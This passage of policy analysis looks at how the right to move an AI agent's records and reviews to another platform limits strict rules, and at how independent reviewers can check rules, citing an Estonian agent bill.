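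A right to move an agent elsewhere puts pressure on a site owner who stays strict for too long. Suppose a seller would lose $500 in sales while she rebuilds her reviews on a new site. Her current site can then impose rules that cost her up to $500 more than a rival's would before she has reason to leave. If she can take her agent's records and reviews with her and moving costs only $50, that limit falls to $50. The right probably needs a law behind it, because the site could refuse to release the records and rivals could refuse to recognise them. Since 2003, American mobile phone companies have had to let customers keep their numbers when they switch. But the right is of little use if every site relies on the same register and its operator has rejected the agent.

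Independent reviewers can check whether the original reason for a strict rule still holds, but the company or government that made the rule can block them by withholding data, choosing a friendly reviewer or ignoring the findings. In Estonia, the Competition Authority and the Data Protection Inspectorate both criticised the agent bill, and no ministry had approved it by the October deadline. The cabinet approved a bill three weeks later. Vahtras had promised revisions, so ministers may have seen a better draft, but the critics could not make them wait for one. A reviewer who could suspend a rule would be harder to ignore, but the rule's maker would usually have to grant that power in advance.
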